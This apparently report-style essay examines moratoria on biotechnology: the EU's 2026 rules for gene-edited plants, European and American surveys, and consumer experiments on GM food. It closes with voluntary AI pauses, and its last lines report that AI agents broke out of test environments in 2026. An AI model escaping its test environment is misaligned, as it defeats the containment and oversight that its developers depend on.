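Strict rules had become harder to enforce since the approval stop, because laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species but cannot always tell an edited plant from a natural mutant. Enforcement was especially hard for imports from the United States, Canada or China, which do not treat such plants as genetically modified. The expected products had also become more attractive. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gave low-gluten wheat as an example, and other candidates included disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize.

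More of the food industry also wanted the change. In the earlier dispute, according to Herzog and Parson, the economic interests favouring GM crops were mainly large agricultural firms and exporting nations, while some European farmers had an interest in keeping the crops out. In 2026 Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the vote a "landmark decision" (Agriland, *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*). ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reported support from 30 organisations across the food business.

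The exclusions help show how much each of these changes mattered. A small edit that makes a plant tolerate a herbicide can be as close to a natural mutation, and as hard to detect, as one that helps it survive a drought. Legislators still kept the herbicide-tolerant plant under the old rules, so scientific equivalence cannot fully explain the reform. An attractive purpose was not enough either, since a drought-tolerant plant with a gene from a bacterium also stays under the old rules. To qualify for lighter treatment, a plant must contain no foreign DNA and have neither of the two traits that defined the first generation of GM crops.

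This only partly supports the idea that visible benefits weaken a restraint. Expected benefits persuaded farmers, food companies and legislators, but European shoppers could not yet buy the promised crops, which companies were selling or developing elsewhere. Legislators might have required a label on edited food if they had counted on consumers to welcome it, but food from category 1 plants needs no GMO label. Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) protested that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders".

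Organic farmers may not use edited plants of either category, but the accidental presence of category 1 material will not breach the organic rules. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the ban in organic farming among the reform's limits, along with the excluded traits, unresolved concerns over patents and the lack of a similar route for edited animals and microbes.

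Switzerland is considering a stricter version of the EU's rules for edited plants. A draft breeding law, which the government put out for consultation in spring 2025, uses the EU's criteria but would require an environmental risk assessment for all such plants, done either in Switzerland or abroad. Consumers would also have to be able to recognise the products. In February 2026 campaigners submitted the Food Protection Initiative, a proposal for a popular vote on matters including genetic engineering in agriculture. By June it appeared to have too few certified signatures to proceed. Opponents of the breeding law could still challenge it if it passes, because 50,000 voters can force a referendum on any new federal act.

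## What opinion surveys show about support over time

Switzerland's parliament has extended its moratorium on GM crops five times, but those votes don't show whether the public still wants it. To find out whether support fades, researchers have to ask the same question for many years. The longest record for biotechnology comes from the Eurobarometer, a series of opinion surveys for EU institutions, which covered the subject in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) compares the last of these surveys, which covered 30,800 people in 32 countries, with the earlier ones.

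### European support for GM food

The table gives the percentage of people who agreed that GM food should be encouraged. It leaves out those who had no opinion, about one in six in 2010.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
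| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Switzerland | 34 | – | – | – | 20 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

Support for GM food fell by at least seven percentage points between 1996 and 2010 in fifteen of the seventeen countries with figures for both years. It stayed about the same in Austria and Denmark, where it was already low in 1996. Across the EU in 2010, 27 percent of people with an opinion supported GM food.

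Support had already dropped in most countries by 1999, when twelve governments announced they would block new approvals. Between 1999 and 2002, while the block was in force, support rose in eight of the fifteen member states and fell in six. The EU approved a new GM crop in 2004, and by 2005 support had fallen in thirteen of the fifteen. People may have worried less while nothing new was reaching the market and more once approvals resumed, but three surveys are too few to establish that.

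The examples in the question also changed. In 1999, interviewers described food that was higher in protein, kept longer or tasted different (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004, *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*). In 2010, they described plants that resisted disease, grew faster or made better food. The new examples sound at least as attractive, so they probably don't explain the decline.

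Support in 2010 was generally lowest in countries that banned GM crops and highest in countries that grew them, although Hungary and Romania were exceptions. The European Commission suggests a link between private attitudes and public policy. Governments may have banned the crops because voters wanted them to, or voters may have taken the bans as a sign of danger.

For Switzerland, the series has only two figures, one from nine years before the moratorium and one from four years after it began. Two figures are too few to show when support fell, but it had clearly not recovered by the second. The industry-funded Swiss poll from around the 2021 extension also found large majorities against GM crops and for the moratorium. The Swiss were unusually wary of technology in general. In 2010 they expected, on average, 4.2 of eight technologies to improve life, compared with 4.9 in the EU, and only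 Austrians expected fewer.

Later Eurobarometer surveys on food safety measured concern rather than support, so their results cannot be added to the table. For Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), interviewers questioned 26,370 people in the 27 member states. When asked to name their worries about food in their own words, 6 percent mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology, while 28 percent mentioned chemical contaminants. Interviewers then listed fifteen topics and asked which ones people had heard of and which of those concerned them most.

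| Topic | Had heard of it | Among their main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| GM ingredients in food or drink | 59% | 25% |
| New biotechnology such as genome editing | 37% | 9% |
| Pesticide residues | 67% | 39% |

Gene editing looks far less controversial than GM food here, partly because fewer people had heard of it. But even among those who had heard of each topic, roughly two in five picked GM ingredients and only a quarter picked gene editing.

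### Medicine compared with food

Europeans were much more favourable to medical biotechnology. In the 2010 survey, 64 percent approved of gene therapy and 63 percent approved of research on stem cells from human embryos, though most of these supporters wanted strict laws. Overall approval of gene therapy had grown since 2005 because the share who approved under strict laws rose from 36 to 52 percent, while the share who approved without special laws fell from 18 to 11 percent.

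The comparison with food is less fair than it looks, because people could approve of gene therapy "as long as this is regulated by strict laws" but had no such option for GM food. The 1999 survey is a better test because interviewers asked the same four questions about seven uses of biotechnology: whether each was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. Gaskell, in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, reports that people rated genetic tests and medicines most favourably and GM food least favourably. The less useful people thought an application was, the riskier and less acceptable they found it.

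Opinion can also improve while a technology is on hold. Several countries had long-standing moratoria on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or cells into people. In 1996 Europeans viewed it even more critically than GM food, but by 2010, 58 percent approved of it. It promised to cure sick people, a benefit that is easier to value than a cheaper harvest.

### Did Europeans reject GM food because they saw no benefit?

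Gaskell and colleagues argued that the public mostly saw no benefit in GM food, whereas many scientists and officials assumed that people understood the benefits and exaggerated the risks. The researchers had first noticed this in group discussions in ten countries, where participants compared new technologies with substitutes they already had. They asked why anyone would modify food when the shops were already full of it, and said it would surely be easier to persuade more people to carry donor cards than to transplant pig organs.

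The researchers then tested the idea on the 1999 survey. They sorted 4,524 people by whether they agreed that GM food would "bring benefits to many people" and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations. They left out people who gave neutral answers or had no opinion.

| | Saw a risk | Saw no risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw a benefit** | 18% of the sample, of whom 52% supported GM food | 14% of the sample, of whom 81% supported it |
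| **Saw no benefit** | 62% of the sample, of whom 17% supported it | 6% of the sample, of whom 27% supported it |

People who saw both a benefit and a risk are the most useful test, because they should have opposed GM food if risk alone was enough to put them off. Just over half of them supported it, three times the share among people who saw only a risk. Seeing a risk went with 29 points less support among people who saw a benefit, compared with 10 points less among people who saw none. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for trust, scientific knowledge, education, sex and general optimism about technology. They concluded that many people who see no benefit decide without considering risk, and that reassuring them about safety is "more or less an irrelevance".

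The figures support a weaker version of that conclusion. Gaskell and colleagues called a perceived benefit a prerequisite for any support, but more than a third of the supporters in their table denied that GM food would benefit many people. About nine in ten opponents saw a risk, so for most of them we cannot tell whether their belief about risk or their belief about benefit came first or mattered more. The clearest evidence comes from people who saw neither benefit nor risk, 73 percent of whom still withheld support. The researchers set this small group aside because they suspected its members had no real opinion.

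People may also decide they dislike GM food and then deny that it has benefits. Gaskell and colleagues acknowledged that they had devised their explanation after seeing the data and had no separate measure of how much weight people gave to benefits and risks.

In the 2010 survey, which Gaskell also led, researchers compared four beliefs about GM food and found that belief in its safety was by far the best predictor of support. Beliefs about benefit, fairness and naturalness each made a smaller difference. The two analyses used different questions, but the later one is hard to reconcile with the claim that risk hardly matters to most opponents.

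The same survey asked about two kinds of disease-resistant apple, both of which would need less pesticide. Fifty-five percent supported an apple with a gene from a wild apple, and 33 percent supported one with a gene from another species, such as a bacterium. Both apples promised the same benefit, so the gap must have come from something else, such as a sense that the first was more natural. Support for the second apple was still slightly higher than support for GM food in general, perhaps because interviewers had mentioned the benefit.

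A lack of visible benefits partly explains why so few Europeans wanted GM food. It may also explain part of the difference from the United States, where 69 percent of people in a matching survey thought GM food useful, compared with 46 percent in Europe.

### American views of genetic engineering and gene-edited children

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, commissioned a telephone survey of 1,273 American adults in late 1986. *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987), its report on the survey, found that 52 percent thought genetically engineered products were at least somewhat likely to be a serious danger to people or the environment. Yet 82 percent wanted the research to continue, including 73 percent of those who expected danger, which shows that people can worry about a technology without wanting to stop it. The survey cannot show whether the public had backed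 the recombinant DNA moratorium, because the moratorium had ended more than eleven years earlier and the NIH had since relaxed most of the rules that followed it.

People did want limits on the release of altered organisms. Eighty-two percent favoured small experimental releases, but only 42 percent would let companies release them on a large scale. Respondents were also more willing to accept a known risk than an unknown one. For an organism that would greatly increase farm production, 55 percent would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing some local species, but only 46 percent would accept a risk described as "unknown, but very remote". If people think this way, a moratorium that gives scientists time to measure a risk could make the public more willing to accept the technology, even if the risk turns out not to be tiny.

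The Office of Technology Assessment reported that a third of respondents at least somewhat agreed that it would be better not to know how to alter cells genetically. It also found that about a quarter held that view and believed that people have "no business meddling with nature".

Polls show little sign that Americans became much more enthusiastic about science while the rules on recombinant DNA were loosening. *Mixed views of biotech*, a report in *Science*, said that 62 percent thought in 1986 that the benefits of science would outweigh its risks, compared with 58 percent in a 1980 poll. A difference that small could be due to chance, and neither figure is about recombinant DNA specifically.

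Support for altering human genes depended heavily on the purpose. In 1986, 42 percent of respondents said that changing the genetic makeup of human cells was morally wrong. But 84 percent approved of doing it to stop children from inheriting a usually fatal disease, and 77 percent approved of doing it to prevent a non-fatal birth defect. A majority accepted changes that patients would pass on to later generations, which scientists were not proposing at the time. In 2017, *A CRISPR New World*, a survey of 2,493 Americans, again found broad support for research on human genetic modification. Women, older people, African Americans, people with less education and people on the political right were less supportive.

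A more recent survey of 2,517 adults, conducted in October 2025, found much more doubt (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing*, 2026). About 48 percent agreed at least somewhat that "humanity should not have the power to edit the germline". Respondents split almost evenly on federal funding for gene-editing research, with 41 percent on each side.

Americans' support for heritable editing appears to have fallen between 1986 and 2025, but the surveys asked different questions, so the drop may not be due to the scandal over He Jiankui's edited babies. The 1986 interviewers asked about preventing particular diseases, while the 2025 respondents had read that germline editing could "treat diseases and enhance human traits". Anyone who welcomed treatment but feared enhancement had to give one answer for both. In 1986, support differed more between the general question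 and the one about a fatal disease than it appears to have changed over the next four decades.

In 2010, 56 percent of Europeans approved of research on enhancing healthy people, only eight points fewer than approved of gene therapy. However, the enhancement question mentioned concentration and memory and did not suggest editing embryos.

The 2025 survey also suggests that the restraint on heritable editing loses little public support because most people did not think they were missing much by waiting. Sixty percent of respondents thought human gene editing would be at least somewhat beneficial to society, but only 34 percent expected it to benefit them personally.

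### Gain-of-function research

No good series of polls tracks opinion on gain-of-function research. The most careful survey is in MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues' *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research* (2020), and they believed it was the first to put such questions to the general public. They surveyed 552 people in the United States and Australia in 2017. The US funding pause was in force for most of that year. Only 23 percent of respondents had heard of infectious disease research that could also cause harm, and 36 percent thought its benefits outweighed its risks.

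MacIntyre and colleagues gave people background information and asked again. The share who found it unacceptable to engineer influenza viruses rose from 28 to 44 percent, and the share who saw a high risk of a laboratory accident rose from 29 to 42 percent. Two-thirds did not change their minds about whether the research was acceptable. The researchers described the information as factual and non-partisan, but it included case studies of biosecurity problems, and the study had no comparison group that read something else. The result shows that opinions formed on so little knowledge can change quickly, and information about vaccines might have shifted them toward support.

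A later poll of registered voters seems to contradict that survey. The Hill's *Poll* found that 67 percent wanted medical research to continue working with viruses "in an attempt to find cures", even if it might create deadlier mutations. The other 33 percent wanted it to stop, even if vaccines and cures came more slowly. The pollsters presented cures as the benefit of continuing and slower cures as the drawback of stopping. They did not mention safer ways to find vaccines or cures, the point on which critics and supporters of the research disagree.

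Many voters still knew little about gain-of-function research in 2026, after years of news coverage. In May, two months before the federal funding prohibition, 55 percent of the 1,060 likely voters in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026) said they were not very familiar or not at all familiar with it. Rasmussen is a partisan pollster, but this question was neutral enough to be useful.

### Where opinion and policy parted

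Britain grew no GM crops commercially even as public support for GM food recovered from 35 percent in 2005 to 44 percent in 2010, the highest in the EU. Supporters were still a minority, and shoppers who no longer objected to GM food had no reason to campaign for it. Companies also needed EU approval, and most other EU governments faced more hostile voters.

Spain kept its permissive policy, and its farmers went on growing insect-resistant maize, even though support fell by almost half between 1996 and 2010. Britain's existing policy also survived a change in opinion, but Spanish farmers had a crop they wanted to keep, whereas British farmers had never had one.

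The EU changed its policy in 2026 without any sign of public demand. The year before, most Europeans had not heard of genome editing in food, and few of those who had were especially worried. But the new law draws much the same line between related and unrelated species as people had drawn between the two apples in 2010. Legislators may have found it easier to relax the rules because far fewer people were paying attention than had been to GM food in 1999.

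The American prohibition on gain-of-function funding also had little to do with any measured shift in public opinion. A minority with strong views about the origin of COVID-19 and a new administration that shared them were enough to bring it about. In the 1980s, a majority of Americans thought strict regulation of biotechnology was necessary, but the NIH had already removed most of its special rules for recombinant DNA, and few people had followed the details closely enough to object.

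The American budget rider against trials of heritable editing does not depend on clear public opposition either, because Congress can renew it whether voters oppose such editing, are divided over it or are indifferent. A restraint that legislators renew routinely needs much less public support than one that has to win another public vote.

### What the answers leave out

All but one of these surveys asked about a technology and not about a moratorium on it. The exception, the Swiss poll, found that more people backed the moratorium than opposed GM crops. Views on a technology can differ from views on a moratorium, since someone who approves of gene therapy may want a pause until it is safer, and someone who dislikes GM food may still think farmers should be free to grow it. Each Eurobarometer wave interviewed different people, so a stable average could hide many people changing their minds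 in opposite directions.

Surveys are also poor at measuring how strongly people feel. In 2010 most Europeans had an opinion on GM food, but only 9 percent had frequently discussed it or looked for information. In 2025, 6 percent raised the subject themselves, while 25 percent chose GM ingredients from a list, which shows how much a prompt can add. Governments usually hear from the smaller group. In Switzerland, where campaigners can force a referendum, a committed few percent can matter more than a majority who share their view but would express it only if asked.

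Many respondents knew little about the technologies they were asked to judge. In another American poll from the 1980s, described in Agres's *US Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*, 39 percent had not heard of genetic engineering, and 80 percent either had not heard of it or felt too poorly informed to comment on its regulation. In 2025, about a third of American respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that human gene editing would make life worse for the average person. When a survey offers no such middle answer, as in the poll on virus research, these people have to pick a side. *Publics' Opinions About Biotechnologies* (Fischhoff and Fischhoff, 2001) cautions that general statements about what the public thinks of biotechnology risk oversimplifying both the public and the technology.

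Hypothetical questions are another problem. In 1986, 78 percent of Americans said they would have their genes corrected if tests showed they were likely to develop a serious genetic disease. No gene therapy had yet succeeded, so respondents did not have to weigh a real treatment's side effects, cost or chance of failure.

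## Experiments on whether benefits change public support

Experiments can show whether seeing a benefit in GM food leads people to support it, because researchers control who hears about a benefit or what price a customer pays. Surveys cannot rule out that people see a benefit because they already support GM food. Most of the relevant experiments concern GM food. They provide some evidence of what happens when people see the advantages of a restricted technology, but much less about substitutes.

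### Fruit stalls and bread stands

John Knight and colleagues set up roadside fruit stalls in New Zealand, Sweden, Belgium, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They sold cherries, strawberries or grapes labelled as organic, local with low spray residues, or "100% spray-free, genetically modified". In fact, all the fruit at each stall was the same ordinary kind. The researchers changed the prices after every 50 customers, and told people the truth after they had chosen but before they paid. The stalls had 2,736 visitors, according to Knight's summary, *GM Food With Consumer Benefits Proves Popular Choice* (Scitizen, 2007).

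At equal prices, organic fruit sold best in every country. The researchers estimated that if organic fruit cost 15 percent more than the market price and GM fruit 15 percent less, GM fruit would take the largest share in New Zealand, Sweden and Germany, and at least 30 percent in France and the United Kingdom. In three countries, they also offered people the same choice on paper, with photographs instead of fruit.

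| Country | Estimated GM share at the stall | Estimated GM share on paper |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 60% | 30% |
| Sweden | 43% | 31% |
| Germany | 36% | 12% |

The researchers thought that people wanted to give socially acceptable answers in surveys but cared more about price when actually shopping. The Fish Site's *Consumers More Likely to Choose GM if Benefits Clear* notes that the researchers inferred this motive and did not measure it.

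Knight concluded that Europeans may accept GM food if its benefits are clear. The stalls provide only limited evidence for this, because every GM label promised spray-free fruit and the researchers varied only the price. Nobody can tell how many sales the promise produced, though many customers mentioned sprays when they explained their choices, which suggests that it helped. In New Zealand, about 27 percent of customers chose GM cherries at the market price, less than half the share expected when GM fruit was discounted and organic fruit cost extra.

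*How would Swiss consumers decide if they had freedom of choice?* (Aerni, Scholderer and Ermen, 2011) reports on a similar experiment with a real GM product during the Swiss moratorium. Between April and July 2008, local people sold maize bread at five stands in Zurich, Bern, Biel and Lausanne. Customers could choose bread made with organic, conventional or GM maize. The GM maize came from Spain, and Switzerland had approved it as food in 1998, although no shop sold it.

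A companion paper, *Do Political Attitudes Affect Consumer Choice?*, gives the results for 3,275 customers. When GM bread cost 30 percent more than conventional bread, the same price as organic, 20.2 percent of customers bought at least one GM loaf. When it cost 30 percent less than conventional bread, 26.6 percent did. Cutting the price by almost half therefore raised the share of buyers by only about six percentage points. The sellers had instructions to praise all three breads equally, so price was the only benefit the experiment tested.

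Each customer also received a questionnaire asking how they had voted on the moratorium in 2005, and 987 returned it. Among those who had bought a single GM loaf, 26.7 percent said they had voted for the moratorium and 25.6 percent against it. The others had not voted or could not remember. The paper found no meaningful relationship between people's votes and their choice of bread, and concluded that Swiss political attitudes to GM food were fairly weak.

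The bread sales are equally consistent with support for the moratorium, which restricts farming and not food sales. A customer could try a loaf out of curiosity and still want to keep GM maize out of Swiss fields. Parliament has kept extending the moratorium since the experiment, so customers' willingness to buy GM bread was a poor predictor of whether it would last.

### Auctions with information about benefits

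Jayson Lusk and colleagues did vary what people heard about benefits. In 2002, during the EU's halt on approvals, they held auctions with 166 shoppers in California, Florida and Texas, 108 in Reading, England, and 98 in Grenoble, France. Lusk (2004), in *United States and European Consumer Demand for Genetically Modified Food*, describes the procedure:

1. Each participant received a cookie with no GM ingredients.
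2. They wrote down the smallest payment they would accept to exchange it for an otherwise identical GM cookie.
3. The five lowest bidders made the exchange, and each received the fifth-lowest bid.
4. Everyone had to eat the cookie they ended up with.

People had good reason to be honest about the lowest payment they would accept to eat a GM cookie. If they asked for less, they might have to eat the cookie for too little money, and if they asked for more, they might miss a payment they would have been glad to take.

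| Payment demanded | United States | England | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $0.25 | Over 65% | 37% | 27% |
| More than $2.00 | 9% | 16% | 52% |

Some participants also read about benefits of biotechnology to the environment, health or poor countries. Lusk, House and colleagues (2004) found in *Effect of Information about benefits of biotechnology on consumer acceptance* that all three kinds of information significantly reduced the payment people demanded. The effect depended on the message, the place and people's earlier attitudes.

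The Grenoble experiment is better evidence than the fruit stalls that hearing about benefits can change behaviour, because it varied the information itself and participants had to eat the food. Benefits to other people also had an effect, even though participants gained nothing personally from better harvests in Africa.

Some people do not respond to benefits at all. Zhang and Wilson (2018), in *How to change consumer perception of crop biotechnology and GMO foods*, showed participants how GM foods could help them personally. Between 35 and 50 percent, depending on the product, still refused to buy the food at any price. One reason, according to research described in the American Marketing Association's *Why Consumers Don't See the Benefit of Genetically Modified Foods* (2018), is that people who object to GM food on moral grounds discount its benefits. Presenting the food openly as man-made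 reduced this tendency.

These results suggest that news of benefits would be more likely to persuade people who worry about a technology's risks than people who think it is morally wrong. A moratorium that needs support from both groups could end even if the moral opponents never changed their minds.

### How a benefit can make a technology seem safer

A benefit might reduce support for a moratorium by convincing people that the technology is worth the risk, or that the risk is smaller than they thought. The second effect is less obvious, because a technology can be both useful and dangerous. Psychologists explain it by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a technology's risks and benefits from their general feeling about it. For example, if people learn something good about nuclear power, they feel better about it and so also judge it to be safer.

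Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this idea in 2000 with 213 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Depending on the student's group, the texts said that the risks were high, the risks were low, the benefits were high or the benefits were low. No text discussed both risks and benefits.

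The students who read that nuclear power was safe lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing new about the benefits. Individual responses were much less consistent. Only half the texts changed the rating they were meant to change. When a text did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time and in the opposite direction 23 percent.

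Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The table shows how each text changed people's rating of the quality it did not discuss.

| What people read | What they rated | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits are high | Risk | Lower | −0.62 |
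| The benefits are low | Risk | Higher | −0.14 |
| The risks are high | Benefit | Lower | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit | Higher | +0.74 |

Three of the four predictions held. Reading about benefits made the technologies seem safer, though only by about seven percent of the scale's range. Reading that the benefits were low did not make the technologies seem more dangerous. Reading about high risks had the strongest effect, so a campaign for a moratorium may be able to lower people's view of a technology's benefits just by talking about its dangers.

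Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment proved that feelings cause the effect. People might reason that governments would not let a very useful technology remain unsafe, or they might treat "risky" and "beneficial" as synonyms for "bad" and "good". Whatever the cause, scientists who advertise the benefits of a suspended technology may also persuade people that there was less reason to suspend it.

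### Why a substitute should work differently

Praise for a substitute gives people no reason to feel better about the suspended technology, so it should not make that technology seem safer. Finucane and colleagues came close to testing this with a text meant to make nuclear power seem less beneficial. They told students that geothermal, solar and wind power could eventually replace it, and that saving energy could do more than nuclear plants did. This did not make students think nuclear power was riskier. When Efendic and colleagues used the same texts, the ones describing low benefits considerably reduced the benefits people perceived but did not increase the perceived risk.

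If substitutes help a moratorium last, they probably do so by making people feel they do not need the suspended technology, not by making it seem more frightening. This support could be fragile, because people would have less reason to keep waiting if they learned that the substitute did not work for everyone.

It is harder to predict how permitted uses of the same technology would affect public support. If a successful somatic treatment made people feel better about gene editing in general, they might also think that editing embryos was safer, even though the treatment provided little evidence about embryos. Embryo screening should carry less of this risk because it is an entirely different method.

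| What people learn about | Effect on the perceived risk of the suspended technology | Effect on support for the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit of the suspended technology | Lower | Lower |
| A substitute that works in a different way | Little or none | The same or higher |
| A permitted use of the same technology | Possibly lower | Could go either way |

Experiments directly support only the first row's effect on perceived risk. The rest of the table is inference. The table applies to the public, whereas insiders' incentives also depend on whether they would lose the alternative by breaking the moratorium, as the payoff model showed.

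### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people about a beneficial alternative to a paused technology changes their support for continuing the moratorium. Nor does anyone appear to have randomly varied the length of a pause on gene editing or AI, or the conditions for ending it, to see which version people would support for longer.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that comes close in some respects. Members of the public and AI researchers imagined that they worked for a company and believed its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some read that the project had safeguards, some read that it did not, and the rest read neither description. The public's support for continuing the project was on average 0.29 points lower than the researchers' on a five-point scale. Participants did not compare the project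 with a substitute.

Other surveys have measured support for restraint directly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) repeated a question about a six-month pause, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) covered slowing AI development and banning AI smarter than humans. Support for a six-month pause is weak evidence of support for a pause that ends only when experts are satisfied. The questions also did not specify what respondents would give up or what they could use instead.

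The 1986 survey of Americans had a similar gap. Interviewers asked about genetic changes to prevent a fatal disease, but did not tell any randomly chosen group that parents could avoid the disease another way. That information might have reduced support considerably, because the case for taking a risk is weaker when a safer method is available.

### Can a purchase predict political support?

Shopping experiments have a clear advantage over surveys because people have to spend money or eat the food. The fruit-stall experiments showed that people may buy far more GM food than their survey answers suggest. Those answers may still reflect how people would vote, however. A shopper chooses food for one household and gives up a discount by refusing GM fruit. A voter helps decide what all farmers may grow, but a single vote is so unlikely to change the result that, as with a survey answer, the voter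 gives up almost nothing by choosing on principle.

Customers at the stalls also risked little, since anyone who regretted buying a GM loaf could choose another kind the next day. The consequences of ending a moratorium on heritable editing or research on dangerous viruses may be irreversible, so people could reasonably demand stronger evidence before supporting that. Purchases are most useful for predicting whether a GM product would sell if a moratorium ended, and are a poor measure of whether the buyers want it to end.

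Survey experiments come closer to the political question, but during a real moratorium, people would keep hearing competing information from companies and campaigners. *Better Dead Than GM-Fed?* reports on auctions in which participants received some of this competing information. Negative information from environmental groups made all consumers more likely to refuse GM products, while verifiable information weakened its effect. In American auctions described by the USDA Economic Research Service, people bid on average 14 percent less for vegetable oil, tortilla chips and potatoes with a GM label, but the amount varied with the type of information and its source. An experiment in which people hear only about benefits therefore probably overstates how much the same message would increase support in a public debate.

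The effect could also grow over time, since knowing several people whom a treatment has cured is very different from reading one paragraph about it. In a review published by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Rowe and Watermeyer found that perceived benefits were consistently linked to acceptance of GM food, but that there were too few large long-term studies to draw firm conclusions about how attitudes had changed. The experiments are good evidence that benefits can change opinion in the short term, but they provide almost no evidence about what would keep people patient for five or ten years.

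### An experiment that would test the idea

Heritable gene editing would suit a direct test, because it has both a substitute and a permitted use that already help patients. All participants would read the same balanced account of the technology and of a proposed moratorium. Researchers would then assign them at random to five groups:

1. People in the comparison group would read nothing more.
2. Others would read how heritable editing might help couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disease.
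3. A third group would read how embryo screening already helps most couples avoid passing on such a disease.
4. A fourth group would read about a patient whom doctors had treated successfully with somatic gene editing.
5. The last group would read about a medical advance unrelated to genes.

The last group is needed because any good news might make people more generous. If embryo screening increased support for the moratorium but the unrelated advance did not, the substitute itself would be the likely cause. Comparing screening with somatic editing would show whether success with the same technology made people less willing to wait.

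Half the participants in each group would read that the moratorium was set to last ten years, and half that it would last until an independent panel judged the technology safe. Everyone would then say whether they wanted to keep the moratorium, end it now or replace it with a permanent ban. They would also rate the technology's risks, its benefits and how much they personally expected to lose by waiting. The researchers could also give each person a small sum to keep or donate to a campaign for or against the moratorium, so that acting on their view would cost them money.

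The researchers would have to question the same people again after a month and after a year. Before the last interview, a randomly chosen half would read a strong argument against the view they had expressed at the start. This would show whether the original effect lasted and whether it persisted after people read a counterargument.

The experiment would need to be large. Suppose that 60 percent of the comparison group supported the moratorium and that reading about a substitute raised this to 65 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

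(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

Five groups would require about 7,300 people. If half the participants dropped out within a year, the researchers would have to start with nearly 15,000. A smaller study could detect a large immediate effect, but it might miss a modest lasting one, which would matter more for a moratorium.

If campaigners forced a referendum on Switzerland's planned law for gene-edited plants, researchers could test whether information about benefits changes how people vote. They could tell randomly chosen voters about the benefits of gene-edited disease-resistant crops, tell others about the benefits of conventionally bred ones, and later ask both groups how they voted.

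## Voluntary pauses in AI development, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers for the kind of pause that biologists had tried. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, eight days before the letter. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

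The signers argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before. A footnote gave the examples of human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics. The letter also quoted principles that AI researchers had drawn up in 2017 at Asilomar, where biologists had ended their own moratorium in 1975.

The precedents for an AI pause were weaker than they sounded. The flu researchers' pause had not reassured their critics. Few scientists had wanted to clone a person or edit a baby's genes, so they gave up little by holding back, whereas in 2023 every large AI company was working on a stronger model.

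### Why no leading developer stopped

Most signers of the 2023 letter were not doing the work they wanted paused. Berg and his colleagues had put off the same experiments they asked other scientists to put off, but a university professor could not have trained a rival to GPT-4. Musk, who also signed, could pay for one, and had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in the month the letter was published.

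The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked for a pause that was public, verifiable and joined by "all key actors". This gave each company a good reason to wait for the others, and nobody was responsible for coordinating them. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly, but no government did.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. A promise to wait might therefore have required little of the company at first, but he did not make one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, objected that a six-month pause would simply benefit China.

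Two later statements drew different supporters. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, but it did not ask them to stop anything.

An October 2025 statement signed by tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser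 to President Trump, but not the heads of the leading AI companies. Nobody had the authority to declare that the conditions for ending the prohibition had been met, which was also the weakness of the "broad societal consensus" that scientists had wanted for heritable gene editing.

### The pauses that companies made in 2026

Companies began pausing some of their own work in 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, often by running code or using the internet.

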